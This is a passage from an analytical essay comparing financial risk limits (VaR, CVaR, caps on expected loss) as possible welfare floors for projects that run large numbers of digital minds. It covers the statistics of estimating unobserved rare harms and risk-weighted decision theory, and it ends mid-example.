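The investor pays for the insurance in the intermediate region by giving up wealth in the other two, so wealth in the worst futures is lower than it would be without a limit. In one of Basak and Shapiro's numerical examples, the floor is 90 per cent of starting wealth and α is 1 per cent. At the edge of the worst region, wealth drops abruptly from 90 per cent of its starting value to about 40 per cent, while an investor without a limit would still have about 45 per cent. Across the cases they tabulate, losses in the worst region are 1 to 10 per cent larger than without a limit. Basak and Shapiro also prove, for a standard family of utility functions and constant market conditions, that the expected size of large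 losses is at least as high with the limit as without it.

A limit can have a much larger effect on a builder. Suppose the builder of the design with two faults has a safety budget of 100. Without a limit, it would spend the money on preventing Y, because that prevents the most suffering, and expected suffering would be 10 units. An any-mind limit of 0.01 per cent, though meant to protect the minds, forces the builder to spend 1 on preventing X. The remaining 99 is not enough to prevent Y, so expected suffering rises to 100,000 units.

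Before the deadline, as a slump brings the uninsured region closer, the investor buys more shares than someone without a limit would, hoping that a recovery will lift wealth back to the floor. A builder under an any-mind limit could have a similar motive once a single mind has fallen, because the bad event has already happened and protecting the other minds cannot change that.

### Limiting expected losses instead

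Basak and Shapiro trace the problem to a limit on the probability of a loss that ignores its size. They propose a limit on expected losses:

E[ξ × (F − W)⁺] ≤ e.

Here (F − W)⁺ is the shortfall below the floor and e is the permitted amount. The expectation weights every loss by its probability and by the state price, so it measures the present value of losses. In the example, a dollar lost in the crash counts three times as much as one lost in the slump.

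The solution again has three regions, but in the worst one the investor now buys partial insurance and ends up with more wealth than someone without a limit. In many of Basak and Shapiro's realistic cases, losses in the worst futures are two to ten times as large under the probability limit as under this one.

This result doesn't directly support CVaR. Basak and Shapiro rejected a tail average for their comparison because it combines a probability level with an expectation, and they wanted to contrast the two. In *Risk management with weighted VaR*, Wei (2018) studied a family of measures that includes VaR and CVaR, and found that both can lead an investor to incur larger losses when losses occur. CVaR counts each unit of loss in the tail equally, so the easiest way to reduce it isn't necessarily to protect the very worst futures.

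A suffering-focused party would probably drop the state prices too, since torment is no worse in a future where money is scarce. Basak and Shapiro report that an unweighted limit leads to similar behaviour and only slightly different numbers. For a welfare floor, the unweighted version caps E[(S − c)⁺], the expected suffering beyond a tolerated amount c. If c is zero, this is the limit on expected suffering.

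### How far the result holds in other markets

VaR limits look less harmful in later models. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg (2002), in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, modelled a market in which half of the investors face such a limit and share prices adjust to what everyone buys. Prices generally fluctuate less than they would without limits, and severe losses are usually less likely. But returns below −25 per cent become more likely when α is a loose 5 per cent, and returns below −30 per cent become more likely when the floor is a very tight 99 per cent of starting wealth. Extreme losses also become more likely when investors spend much of their wealth along the way. Berkelaar and colleagues attribute these exceptions to a switch to "gambling" in bad futures.

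The calmer prices should give builders little reassurance. In this model, investors under a limit usually want fewer shares, and the market becomes less volatile until someone is willing to hold them, but no similar mechanism makes a software fault less dangerous when builders try to avoid it.

*Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2013) adds sudden crashes to Basak and Shapiro's model. If investors demand extra compensation for crash risk, an investor under a VaR limit comes closer to insuring every future, and does better than an investor without a limit in more of the bad ones. In the original example, the investor leaves futures uninsured when their state price is above 2.23. If the market prices crashes as though they were one and a half times as frequent as they are, the correct boundary is 3.51. An investor who overlooks the crashes and keeps using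 2.23 leaves too many futures uninsured and unknowingly breaks the limit. A builder who leaves sudden shared faults out of its model could make the same mistake.

Checking the limit repeatedly also helps curb risk-taking. Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, argue that the earlier results came from models in which the limit applies only once or the investor's plans are inconsistent over time. When the VaR limit is re-evaluated throughout, as is common practice, their trader always takes less risk than one without a limit. The thesis *Portfolio management with dynamic risk limits* also finds that an extra check before the deadline reduces the incentive to take extreme risks, whether the limit is on VaR or expected losses.

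A welfare floor could include similar checks, but a builder who fails one may already be responsible for a billion running minds, and may not be able to correct the problem as quickly as a trader, who can sell shares within minutes.

### Parties with little to lose from a disaster

Basak and Shapiro's investor dislikes large losses even without a limit. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, studied a trader who hardly minds them. A trader who bankrupts a bank loses a job and perhaps a reputation, whether the bank loses one billion dollars or a hundred billion. Such a trader has S-shaped utility, meaning that each extra dollar of gain matters less than the one before, and so does each extra dollar of loss.

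They proved that in many standard market models, a CVaR limit doesn't reduce the utility that such a trader can reach at all. Suppose average losses in the worst 1 per cent of futures may not exceed a million dollars. The trader can sell insurance against a disaster in either of two versions:

| Probability of the disaster | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | CVaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a million | 10 billion | 10,000 | 1 million |
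| one in a billion | 10 trillion | 10,000 | 1 million |

Both contracts just meet the limit, ignoring the premium the buyer pays. But the premium is likely to be higher for the rarer disaster, because money is scarcest in the worst futures. If buyers pay 10 times the expected loss for the first contract and 100 times for the second, the trader collects 100,000 dollars and 1 million dollars respectively. If the trader's distress grows as the square root of the loss, the second contract also reduces expected distress from 0.1 to about 0.003. In these models the ratio of price to probability has no upper bound, so the trader can raise any sum by making the disaster rarer and larger.

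An ordinary limit on expected losses would also fail here, because the expected loss is 10,000 dollars in both rows. Basak and Shapiro's weighted limit, however, would cap the money the trader can raise this way, because the expected loss weighted by state prices equals the price a buyer pays for the contract. Armstrong and Brigo recommend limiting the expected value of a function that grows faster than the loss. If that function is the square of the loss, the second contract counts a thousand times as much as the first. For a welfare floor, this would mean squaring total suffering before averaging it.

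Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, found that every coherent measure can fail in this way if the trader can buy unlimited quantities at a fixed price, because doubling a position only doubles its measured risk. If returns follow a bell curve, a 99 per cent CVaR limit fails only when expected return above the risk-free rate is at least 2.665 times the standard deviation, a ratio they consider unrealistic over a year or less. For options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, whether the limit failed depended heavily on the probability model. Under some plausible models with fat tails, the limit was ineffective even when it covered only a very small tail.

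Such limits can still affect a company that cares only about its surplus. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) reports that a VaR limit makes the company protect itself in many intermediate futures and lowers its probability of complete default. In the worst futures, the company ends up with nothing, as it would without the limit.

Repeated checks can also restrain the trader, but not always. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) shows that a sufficiently strict limit, applied throughout, caps how much of a risky asset the trader can hold at any moment. The paper argues that the limit can become ineffective again if the trader can trade derivatives, because a series of short contracts can pass every check while exposing the bank to vast losses.

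### Where builders differ from investors

The comparison with investors holds as long as the builder has an aim of its own, can choose which dangers to remove, and must sacrifice more of that aim to remove some dangers than others. It will then look for the way to comply that sacrifices the least, regardless of the rule's purpose.

But an investor's losses reduce the investor's own wealth. In Basak and Shapiro's model, the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the investor keeps some money even in the uninsured futures. A growth-oriented party may place no weight on suffering itself, in which case it has no comparable reason to limit how severe the suffering gets. It would still lose flourishing minds in a disaster, and perhaps its business, but those losses are limited and the suffering may not be. In this respect it is closer to Armstrong and Brigo's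 trader than to the investor.

Investors also face market prices that make the worst futures the most expensive to insure against, whereas the cost of preventing a fault depends on engineering and need not rise with the suffering the fault causes. If X cost 100 to prevent and Y cost 1, a builder under an any-mind limit of 1 per cent would prevent Y, the far worse fault. Under the stricter limit of 0.01 per cent, the builder would still prevent only X, because preventing Y alone would leave a 1 per cent chance of a fall. A suffering-focused party therefore needs to know what the main safeguards cost to predict what a probability limit will achieve.

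The other difference is that Armstrong and Brigo's trader can keep enlarging the disaster, while a welfare floor can come with a cap on population size. Such a cap would not stop a builder from neglecting the most expensive faults. Basak and Shapiro's investor can't lose more than a fixed budget, but still leaves the worst outcomes uninsured.

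## Estimating the risk of states that have not yet occurred

The figures for designs A, B and C are stipulated. A real builder would have to estimate them, and would probably cite the fact that a certain number of minds have lived out their lives without any falling below the threshold. The strength of this evidence depends on which limit the parties agreed to and on whether each mind could have fallen below the threshold independently of the others.

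### The rule of three

Suppose each mind independently has the same probability p of falling, and n minds have lived without a fall. The probability of such a record is (1 − p)^n. A high p would have made it unlikely, so an assessor can rule out every p that gives the record a probability below 5 per cent. The highest value left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. At 99 per cent confidence the bound is 4.6/n.

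*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who report no complications. Even when no complications occur, a small sample can leave a large risk possible. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives an example in which seven patients all keep their hearing during chemotherapy. This result shows, at 90 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 31 per cent of patients would lose their hearing.

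Supporting a claim that the risk per mind is at most one in a million takes 3 million observed lives in which the state never occurs. To keep the chance that any of a billion independent minds enters the state below one in a million, the risk per mind must be about 10⁻¹⁵. Supporting that claim takes 3 × 10¹⁵ such lives, three million times that population. If a billion machines each simulated a whole life every hour, the test would last about 340 years.

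Aviation engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in ten hours. If it handles ten inputs a second, the permitted failure rate is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, the expected wait for one failure is 114 years, even with 10,000 copies being tested at once.

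A builder might instead extrapolate from the software's improvement during debugging. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to 0.08 per cent over six stages of debugging. A line fitted to those rates implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing minds also raises a moral problem, because a test large enough to rule out a risk would probably cause some of the suffering if that risk were real. If the true risk is 3/n, running n minds puts three of them below the floor on average. The 3/n bound also assumes that monitors detect every fall below the floor. If they detect only a share d of falls, the bound rises to 3/(dn), and if they can't detect a certain kind of suffering at all, a clean record gives no bound on it.

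### When a billion lives are one observation

In design B, every mind falls or none does. Watching a second mind therefore adds no information, and the whole project counts as one trial, so n is 1. The exact formula then gives 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. After a billion untroubled lives, the builder can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of the common fault is at most 95 per cent. To support a limit of one in a million, the builder would need about 3 million independent projects.

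A real design might have both an independent risk p for each mind and a common fault with probability q. A clean record for N minds then has probability (1 − q)(1 − p)^N. A clean record for a billion minds limits p to about three in a billion but still allows q to be as high as 95 per cent.

Statisticians often express the loss of information from dependence as an effective sample size:

n_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

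where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the falls of any two minds. With a billion minds and a correlation of just 0.01, n_eff is about 100. The formula describes the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to records with no falls. Such a record also gives no way to estimate ρ, because there are no falls to compare.

What counts as a separate trial depends on how the fault arises. If an error in the original program makes every mind suffer from its first moment, running a few minds will reveal it. If the danger comes from software updates, each update is a trial, and a thousand harmless updates of a similar kind support an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the chance that the next one causes harm. The parties therefore learn more about shared faults from small pilot projects built separately from scratch than from one enormous project, unless the fault appears only at scale.

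The builder could also run separately developed versions and claim that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment can establish independence for very reliable software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If the true rate of joint failure were a thousand times higher, a hundred-year test would have only an 8 per cent chance of observing a joint failure. Experiments can refute independence for less reliable software. Knight and Leveson did so by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and finding far more coincident errors than independence predicts.

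A builder who promises a one-in-a-million limit on a shared fault therefore relies on engineering arguments about how the system works. Those arguments may be good, but the other party has to judge them by their reasoning, because the record of past lives provides almost no evidence for the limit.

### Averages that no sample can bound

An upper limit on expected suffering is even harder to verify. Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, without some restriction on the distribution, no sample, however large, can give an informative bound on a mean. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, explain that a tiny probability of an extremely unfavourable value can change the mean greatly while hardly affecting the sample.

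A short proof in *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) also applies to a welfare floor. Suppose an assessor observes no suffering in a million independent projects and concludes, with 95 per cent confidence, that expected suffering is at most 1,000 units per project. If a design has a one-in-ten-million chance per project of a disaster causing a trillion units of suffering, its expected suffering is 100,000 units per project, but a million projects would still pass without a disaster about 90 per cent of the time. The assessor's method would therefore be wrong about 90 per cent of the time for this design, although 95 per cent confidence allows an error rate of at most 5 per cent. Raising the bound would not help, because a larger disaster with the same probability could push expected suffering above any bound.

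The obstacle works in only one direction here. Since S is never negative, no hidden outcome can pull the mean down, and Zhu and Duchi show how to test whether a non-negative quantity has a mean above a given level. Divide the total suffering in each project by the cap b to get x₁, x₂ and so on, and calculate

T = min over t from 0 to 1 of 1 / [(1 − t + t·x₁) × (1 − t + t·x₂) × …].

If the design meets its cap, T has at most a 5 per cent chance of being 5 per cent or lower, however few projects there are. Wang and Zhao had conjectured this in 2003. Suppose nine pilot projects contain no suffering and a tenth contains 1,000 times the cap. T is then about 2.6 per cent, which is good evidence that the design breaks its cap. If the tenth contains 100 times the cap, T is 24 per cent and the evidence is weak. Experience can therefore show that a design breaks a cap on expected suffering, but not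 that it meets one.

A known maximum changes this. If S can never exceed M, then a clean record over n independent projects gives

E[S] ≤ M × 3/n.

If none of the recorded projects contained suffering, no valid method can give a noticeably better bound, because such a bound would fail for a design that produces either zero or M units of suffering. When some projects do contain suffering, the assessor can use the interval in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (2026), which is valid for any sample size when the range of possible values is known.

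For a billion minds that can each suffer at most 1,000 units, M is a trillion. It then takes 3 billion clean projects to show that expected suffering is at most 1,000 units. If the contract allows only a thousand minds per project, M is a million and 3,000 clean projects are enough. The parties could start with a small M and raise it, up to n × b/3, as clean projects accumulate.

The maximum has to come from physics or engineering, such as a fixed number of minds and an automatic shutdown, not from the largest amount of suffering seen so far. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes a method that needs only a known upper bound on the variance or a similar moment, which is a weaker condition. But the parties must know that bound in advance too, and an engineer can enforce a shutdown time more easily than a variance.

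### Estimating the tail average

CVaR has the same problem. It is never lower than expected suffering, so any valid upper bound on CVaR would also be an upper bound on E[S], and no such bound exists without a restriction on the tail. With a maximum M and a clean record, the bound is 3M/(n(1 − β)), or M if that is lower. For a maximum of a trillion units and a 99 per cent CVaR limit of 100,000, the builder again needs 3 billion clean projects.

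When the record includes suffering, the usual estimate of CVaR is the average of the worst share 1 − β of the observations. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average approaches the true value as the sample grows, even when the usual estimate of VaR keeps jumping between two values. But it uses very little of the data. A thousand projects provide ten observations for the 99 per cent tail, and a million provide one at 99.9999 per cent, so a single disaster can dominate the estimate or be missing from it.

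One recent remedy is to cut off extreme losses before averaging. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) finds that this makes estimates more stable and limits the resulting error, if certain moments of the losses are finite. This may suit someone training a prediction model on noisy data, but for a welfare floor, the extreme losses are the ones the parties most want to measure.

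Extreme value theory instead uses the moderately bad outcomes to estimate the very bad ones. For a wide class of distributions, the part beyond a high enough level looks approximately like a generalised Pareto distribution, a family that includes both thin and fat tails. In the fat-tailed case, the level that S exceeds with a small probability r follows from a more common level exceeded with probability r₀:

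VaR at r ≈ VaR at r₀ × (r₀/r)^ξ.

The exponent ξ (xi, unrelated here to state prices) is 1/a, where a is the Pareto index. An analyst estimates it from the largest observations. Suppose S exceeds 100 units in 1 per cent of 10,000 projects, and the worst 100 give an estimate of 0.7 for ξ. The standard error is about 0.7/√100 = 0.07, so a 95 per cent range is 0.56 to 0.84. The table gives extrapolations to a probability of one in a million.

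| ξ | VaR at 99.9999% | CVaR at 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | about 17,000 | about 40,000 |
| 0.70 | about 63,000 | about 210,000 |
| 0.84 | about 230,000 | about 1.4 million |

Both ends of the range fit the data, but the CVaR at one end is about 36 times the CVaR at the other. The range also assumes that the Pareto shape is exact beyond the 1 per cent level. *On Uniform Confidence Intervals for the Tail Index and the Extreme Quantile* (2022) proves that an interval for ξ must allow for the worst error that a departure from that shape could cause if it is to be both as short as possible and reliable across a broad family of distributions. Newer techniques keep the assumption. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) uses it to extrapolate from intermediate to extreme levels, and *An Extreme Value Perspective on Learning Stress Laws* (2026)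 combines extreme value theory with a generative model trained on 1,000 observations. In a heavy-tailed test, the second method estimated VaR and CVaR well at moderate levels but noticeably less well at 99.9 per cent.

A more basic doubt about using extrapolation for a welfare floor is that it relies on the worst outcomes coming from the same process as the moderately bad ones. Suppose a design has both A's independent falls and B's common fault. Ten thousand projects would probably all show about a thousand fallen minds each, give or take about a hundred, and the fitted tail would be thin. No one could infer from those counts that a separate mechanism can make a billion minds fall at once.

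### Scoring forecasts of the tail

If nobody can measure a design's risk directly, the parties might pay forecasters to estimate it and score their estimates against what happens. This works only if forecasters earn the best score by reporting honestly. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule gives a forecaster the lowest expected penalty for reporting its true value.

The mean is elicitable because forecasting the mean minimises the average squared error. VaR is elicitable too. At 99 per cent, the scoring rule penalises each unit of error 99 times as much when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below, and the average penalty is lowest when the forecast is the level that S exceeds 1 per cent of the time.

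Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR has no such rule. Design B has a CVaR of 100,000 units at 99 per cent, and so does a design that causes exactly 100,000 units in every future. If a scoring rule worked, a forecast of 100,000 would have the lowest expected penalty under each design. If a coin toss decides which design runs, the expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties under the two designs, so 100,000 would still have the lowest. But the true CVaR of the mixture is about 150,000, because the worst 1 per cent of outcomes now includes B's disaster, and the rest of that 1 per cent consists of outcomes of 100,000.

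Fissler and Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and CVaR are elicitable together. If a forecaster reports v for VaR and a positive number e for CVaR, one rule that works when VaR is unique is the penalty

ln e + [v + (S − v)⁺/(1 − β)] / e.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula implies that the bracket's expected value is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that this minimum is the true CVaR. With v at the true VaR, the penalty is lowest when e equals the true CVaR. A contract that pays for forecasts of CVaR should therefore require a forecast of VaR as well.

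Scoring forecasts requires many outcomes, though. Until design B's fault occurs, a forecaster who gives it a probability of zero will usually score better than one who reports an honest estimate.

### What banks check

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at 99 per cent with expected shortfall, its name for CVaR, at 97.5 per cent as the basis for market-risk capital. When losses follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but expected shortfall is the higher of the two when the tail is fat.

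The Committee kept VaR for backtesting, or comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened. Under the standard it finalised in 2019, a bank counts the days in a year on which its trading loss exceeded the one-day VaR at 99 per cent. About 2.5 such exceptions are normal in 250 trading days. Capital requirements start to rise at five exceptions. An individual trading desk can no longer use its own model to calculate capital if it has more than 12 exceptions at 99 per cent or more than 30 at 97.5 per cent.

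Counting exceptions is a weak test even with 250 observations a year. A bank whose losses exceed its VaR on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as they should, has a 44 per cent chance of four exceptions or fewer. The count also tests only a probability limit, whereas the capital rule uses a tail average. A supervisor can compare the average loss on exception days with the forecast, but at the 97.5 per cent level there are only about six such days a year.

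Regulators of digital minds could copy this system for small, frequent faults, using a few hundred comparable projects in place of trading days. It would provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-million shared fault.

### Limits that hold for every plausible distribution

Instead of settling on one estimate, the parties can agree on a set of distributions they consider plausible and require the limit to hold for all of them:

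CVaR_β(S) ≤ b for every distribution in the set.

Limits on expected suffering or on a probability can take the same "distributionally robust" form. The builder allows for the uncertainty by running fewer minds. The table shows how many minds design A could have under a 99 per cent CVaR limit of 1,084 units. Design A just meets this limit with a billion independent minds.

| What the parties take as known | CVaR of a billion minds | Minds allowed |
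|---|---|---|
| Each mind's risk, and that falls are independent | 1,084 | 1 billion |
| Only the mean and standard deviation of S | about 1,315 | about 800 million |
| Only each mind's risk | 100,000 | about 11 million |
| Only that each mind's risk is at most one in 100,000 | 1 million | about 1.1 million |

The second row uses the standard result that, among all distributions with a given mean and standard deviation, the highest CVaR is the mean plus √(β/(1 − β)) standard deviations. At 99 per cent, this puts the CVaR about ten standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.665 for a bell curve. At 99.9999 per cent, it is a thousand standard deviations above. A billion independent minds would meet a limit of 1,156 units at that level, but under this worst-case bound the builder could run only about 1.3 million. The third row allows any dependence between the minds, so in the worst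 case they all fall together, as in design B.

A cap on expected suffering requires nothing extra in the third row, because correlation does not affect the expectation, but it is as sensitive as CVaR to an error in the per-mind risk.

The choice of set therefore matters as much as the choice of measure. A small set may omit the disaster that occurs, while a large one may exclude every design worth building. In the second row, a standard deviation of 31.6 already excludes design B, whose standard deviation is a million.

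The parties can also admit that their whole model may be wrong. Let δ (delta) be the probability that it is, and suppose that anything up to M could then happen. If E₀ is the expected suffering according to the model, the robust limit becomes

(1 − δ) × E₀ + δ × M ≤ b.

Even if E₀ is zero and the parties are 99.9 per cent sure of their model, a cap of 1,000 units limits M to a million units. If each mind can suffer up to 1,000 units, that allows a thousand minds, and running a billion would require a δ of at most one in a billion. A probability limit treated in the same way can't be set below δ, because the bad event might be certain if the model is wrong.

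## Whether the worst outcomes should count for more than their probability

Parties who agree on every probability can still disagree about how much weight the worst futures deserve. A 99 per cent CVaR limit gives the worst 1 per cent of futures a hundred times the weight of their probability and gives the rest no weight. A suffering-focused party that asks for such a limit needs a moral reason for it, because a growth-oriented party can reply that even the worst futures should count only in proportion to their probability.

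### Weighting outcomes by rank

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak compares two people who both prefer a certain 50 dollars to a coin toss that pays 100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly 50 dollars for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally, but would rather be sure of 50 than risk getting nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both choices by assuming that the second 50 dollars matter less than the first, which is true only of Alice. Buchak thinks Bob is rational too, because his probabilities and utilities don't settle how he should pursue his aims when he can't be sure of achieving them, and reasonable people may differ on this.

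Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, builds on work by the economist Quiggin. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. For three outcomes with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ u₃,

REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂).

The function r(p) rises from 0 to 1 as the probability p rises from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin toss for 100 dollars is worth only 25 dollars to Bob, because a one-half chance of the improvement counts as one-quarter.

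For suffering, the sum runs the other way. It starts from zero and adds each further step of suffering, weighted by a function h of the probability of reaching it, where h(p) = 1 − r(1 − p). With possible totals s₁ < s₂ < …,

weighted suffering = h(P(S ≥ s₁)) × s₁ + h(P(S ≥ s₂)) × (s₂ − s₁) + …

CVaR is a special case. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) shows that its weighting rises in a straight line to 1 at a probability of 1 − β, then stays flat. According to *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014), VaR is also a special case, with a weighting that jumps from 0 to 1 at the same point.

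| Rule | Weight h(p) | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected suffering | p | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | 2p − p² | about 1,018 | about 2,000 |
| CVaR at 99% | 100p, up to a maximum of 1 | about 1,084 | 100,000 |
| VaR at 99% | 0 up to p = 1%, then 1 | about 1,074 | 0 |

Someone who values a coin toss for 100 dollars at 25 dollars is quite cautious, yet the function that describes this caution only doubles the weight of design B's disaster. With r(p) = p¹⁰⁰, the disaster would get about the same hundredfold weight as under CVaR, but the coin toss would be worth far less than a cent. A party can choose a function that is steep only for the very worst outcomes, but people's everyday caution about money then gives little reason to choose it.

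The flat piece of CVaR's weighting is harder to defend. Suppose a design has a 1 per cent chance of a million units of suffering and otherwise causes none. Its CVaR at 99 per cent is a million, and it stays a million even if the builder adds 999,999 units to every other future. Buchak requires r to be strictly increasing so that every possible improvement counts. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, points out that when an outcome has no weight, making it better or worse can't change the ranking. Mixed CVaR avoids this problem if part of the weight goes to expected suffering, because every future then affects the score. With half the weight on expected suffering and half on the 99 per cent level, A scores about 1,042 units and B 50,500.

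### Pettigrew's argument

Buchak's theory says that people may be averse to risk, which falls short of saying that morality requires it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, tries to close the gap. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future and to improve the lives in it. His first argument has four premises:

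1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Choosers should use their own probabilities and attitudes to risk, if these are rational and reasonable, but must measure outcomes by their moral value.
4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse person who does this should prefer hastening human extinction to doing nothing or to promoting a long happy future.

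A second argument changes the third premise so that people must combine the risk attitudes of everyone their choice may affect, giving extra weight to the more cautious. Pettigrew supports this with a case in which eight hikers are roped together and the leader must decide whether to continue across a dangerous stretch without consulting the others. Five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. With this premise, everyone should favour extinction whatever their own attitude to risk, because most people are averse to risk and probably will remain so.

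The fourth premise rests on a model with four futures. One unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. The last two columns show each future's value multiplied by its probability and by its weight under r(p) = p^1.5, respectively.

| Future | Value | Probability | Value × probability | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | one in 100,000 | 100 trillion | about 0.32 trillion |
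| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | about 0.1 trillion | about 0.1 trillion |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 100 | about 150 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | one in 10 million | −1 trillion | −1.5 trillion |

A donation that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000 makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. This raises expected value by about a billion units but lowers risk-weighted value by about 9 million. A donation that makes extinction more likely raises risk-weighted value by a similar amount. The expected and risk-weighted calculations use the same probabilities and utilities.

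The weight of the miserable future rises by only half, while that of the happy future falls to about a three-hundredth of its probability, and this second change accounts for most of the result. A limit on S has no counterpart to that change because it ignores happiness. The argument therefore gives little support for weighting suffering more heavily, though it could lead a risk-averse, growth-oriented party to want fewer minds. The result also depends on the numbers, since with an exponent of 1.5, making the happy future three times as good reverses it. In an earlier paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022), Pettigrew notes that Buchak used her theory to reach a different conclusion, that we should spend money on averting extinction before improving the health of people alive today.

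Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism and does not recommend that anyone act on it. He says he doesn't know what to conclude, and hopes readers will think harder about the place of risk in moral decisions.

### Replies to Pettigrew

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, argue that hastening extinction is a poor way to prevent a miserable future, even for someone very averse to risk. Working against permanent totalitarianism or factory farming could reduce the probability of misery by the same amount and make something better than extinction more likely instead. Realistic routes to extinction, such as war, would also cause suffering and might make a miserable future more likely. Similarly, a suffering-focused party can give the worst outcomes heavy weight and still prefer safer designs to a ban, if others will build minds anyway.

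Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that someone choosing for others should adopt their attitudes to risk. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer a certain small benefit to a gamble with a 98 per cent chance of the same benefit, a 1 per cent chance of a large one and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Both also prefer a 1 per cent chance of the large benefit to a 2 per cent chance of the small one. The first policy gives Ann the certain benefit and Bob the 1 per cent chance, and the second gives Ann the gamble and Bob the 2 per cent chance. Ann and Bob each prefer the first policy. But the lotteries can be linked so that, under either policy, there is a 1 per cent chance that one person gets the small benefit and the other gets the large one, and otherwise just one person gets the small benefit. An impartial policymaker then has no reason to prefer either policy, so Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude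 that a preference about risk probably doesn't show what is in someone's interest. They explain the case of the hikers by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent.

Their objection about future people applies even more directly to engineered minds. A couple can raise a child in a quiet suburb, where it will grow up cautious, or in a slightly less pleasant city, where it will grow up to like risk. In both places the child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. If the parents evaluate each option by the attitude the child would have there, they should choose the city, although every outcome there is slightly worse. A builder controls a mind's attitudes far more than parents do, and could relax its own limit by designing minds that enjoy gambling. Mogensen argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that no known way of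 combining people's risk attitudes both respects them when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies. The weight a welfare floor gives to the worst outcomes therefore has to come from the parties' own moral judgement.

### The independence axiom

Rank-based weights violate the same axiom of expected utility theory as chance constraints do, because mixing the same third gamble into two options can reverse a preference between them.

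Buchak discusses the best-known violation, due to the economist Allais:

- First choice: a 10 per cent chance of 5 million dollars, or an 11 per cent chance of 1 million.
- Second choice: an 89 per cent chance of 1 million, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, or 1 million for certain.

Most people take the 5 million gamble in the first choice and the certain million in the second. Within each choice, both options share an 89 per cent chance of the same result, which is nothing in the first choice and a million in the second. The two choices are otherwise identical, so no assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. But if 5 million has a utility of 2, 1 million has a utility of 1, and r(p) = p², the options score 0.02 and 0.0121 in the first choice and 0.9901 and 1 in the second, which matches both preferences.

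A defender of expected utility can say that getting nothing is worse in the second choice because it comes with regret at having turned down a certain million. This defence doesn't apply to suffering, since torment feels the same to a mind whether or not its builder had a safer alternative. The same fact supports the axiom, because if the badness of a future depends only on what happens in it, it is hard to see why its weight should depend on what would have happened in others. Buchak answers that a chooser evaluates the whole range of possible outcomes, and may care about the worst part of that range without thinking that any single outcome has become worse.

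### A plan that changes midway

Violating independence can also make a party abandon its own plan. Suppose a fault has a 1 per cent chance of appearing after launch, and if it appears, the builder must choose between two repairs. A restart certainly causes 500 units of suffering. A patch works nine times out of ten, but causes 1,000 units if it fails.

| Repair | CVaR at 99% before launch | CVaR at 99% once the fault appears |
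|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100 | 1,000 |
| Restart | 500 | 500 |

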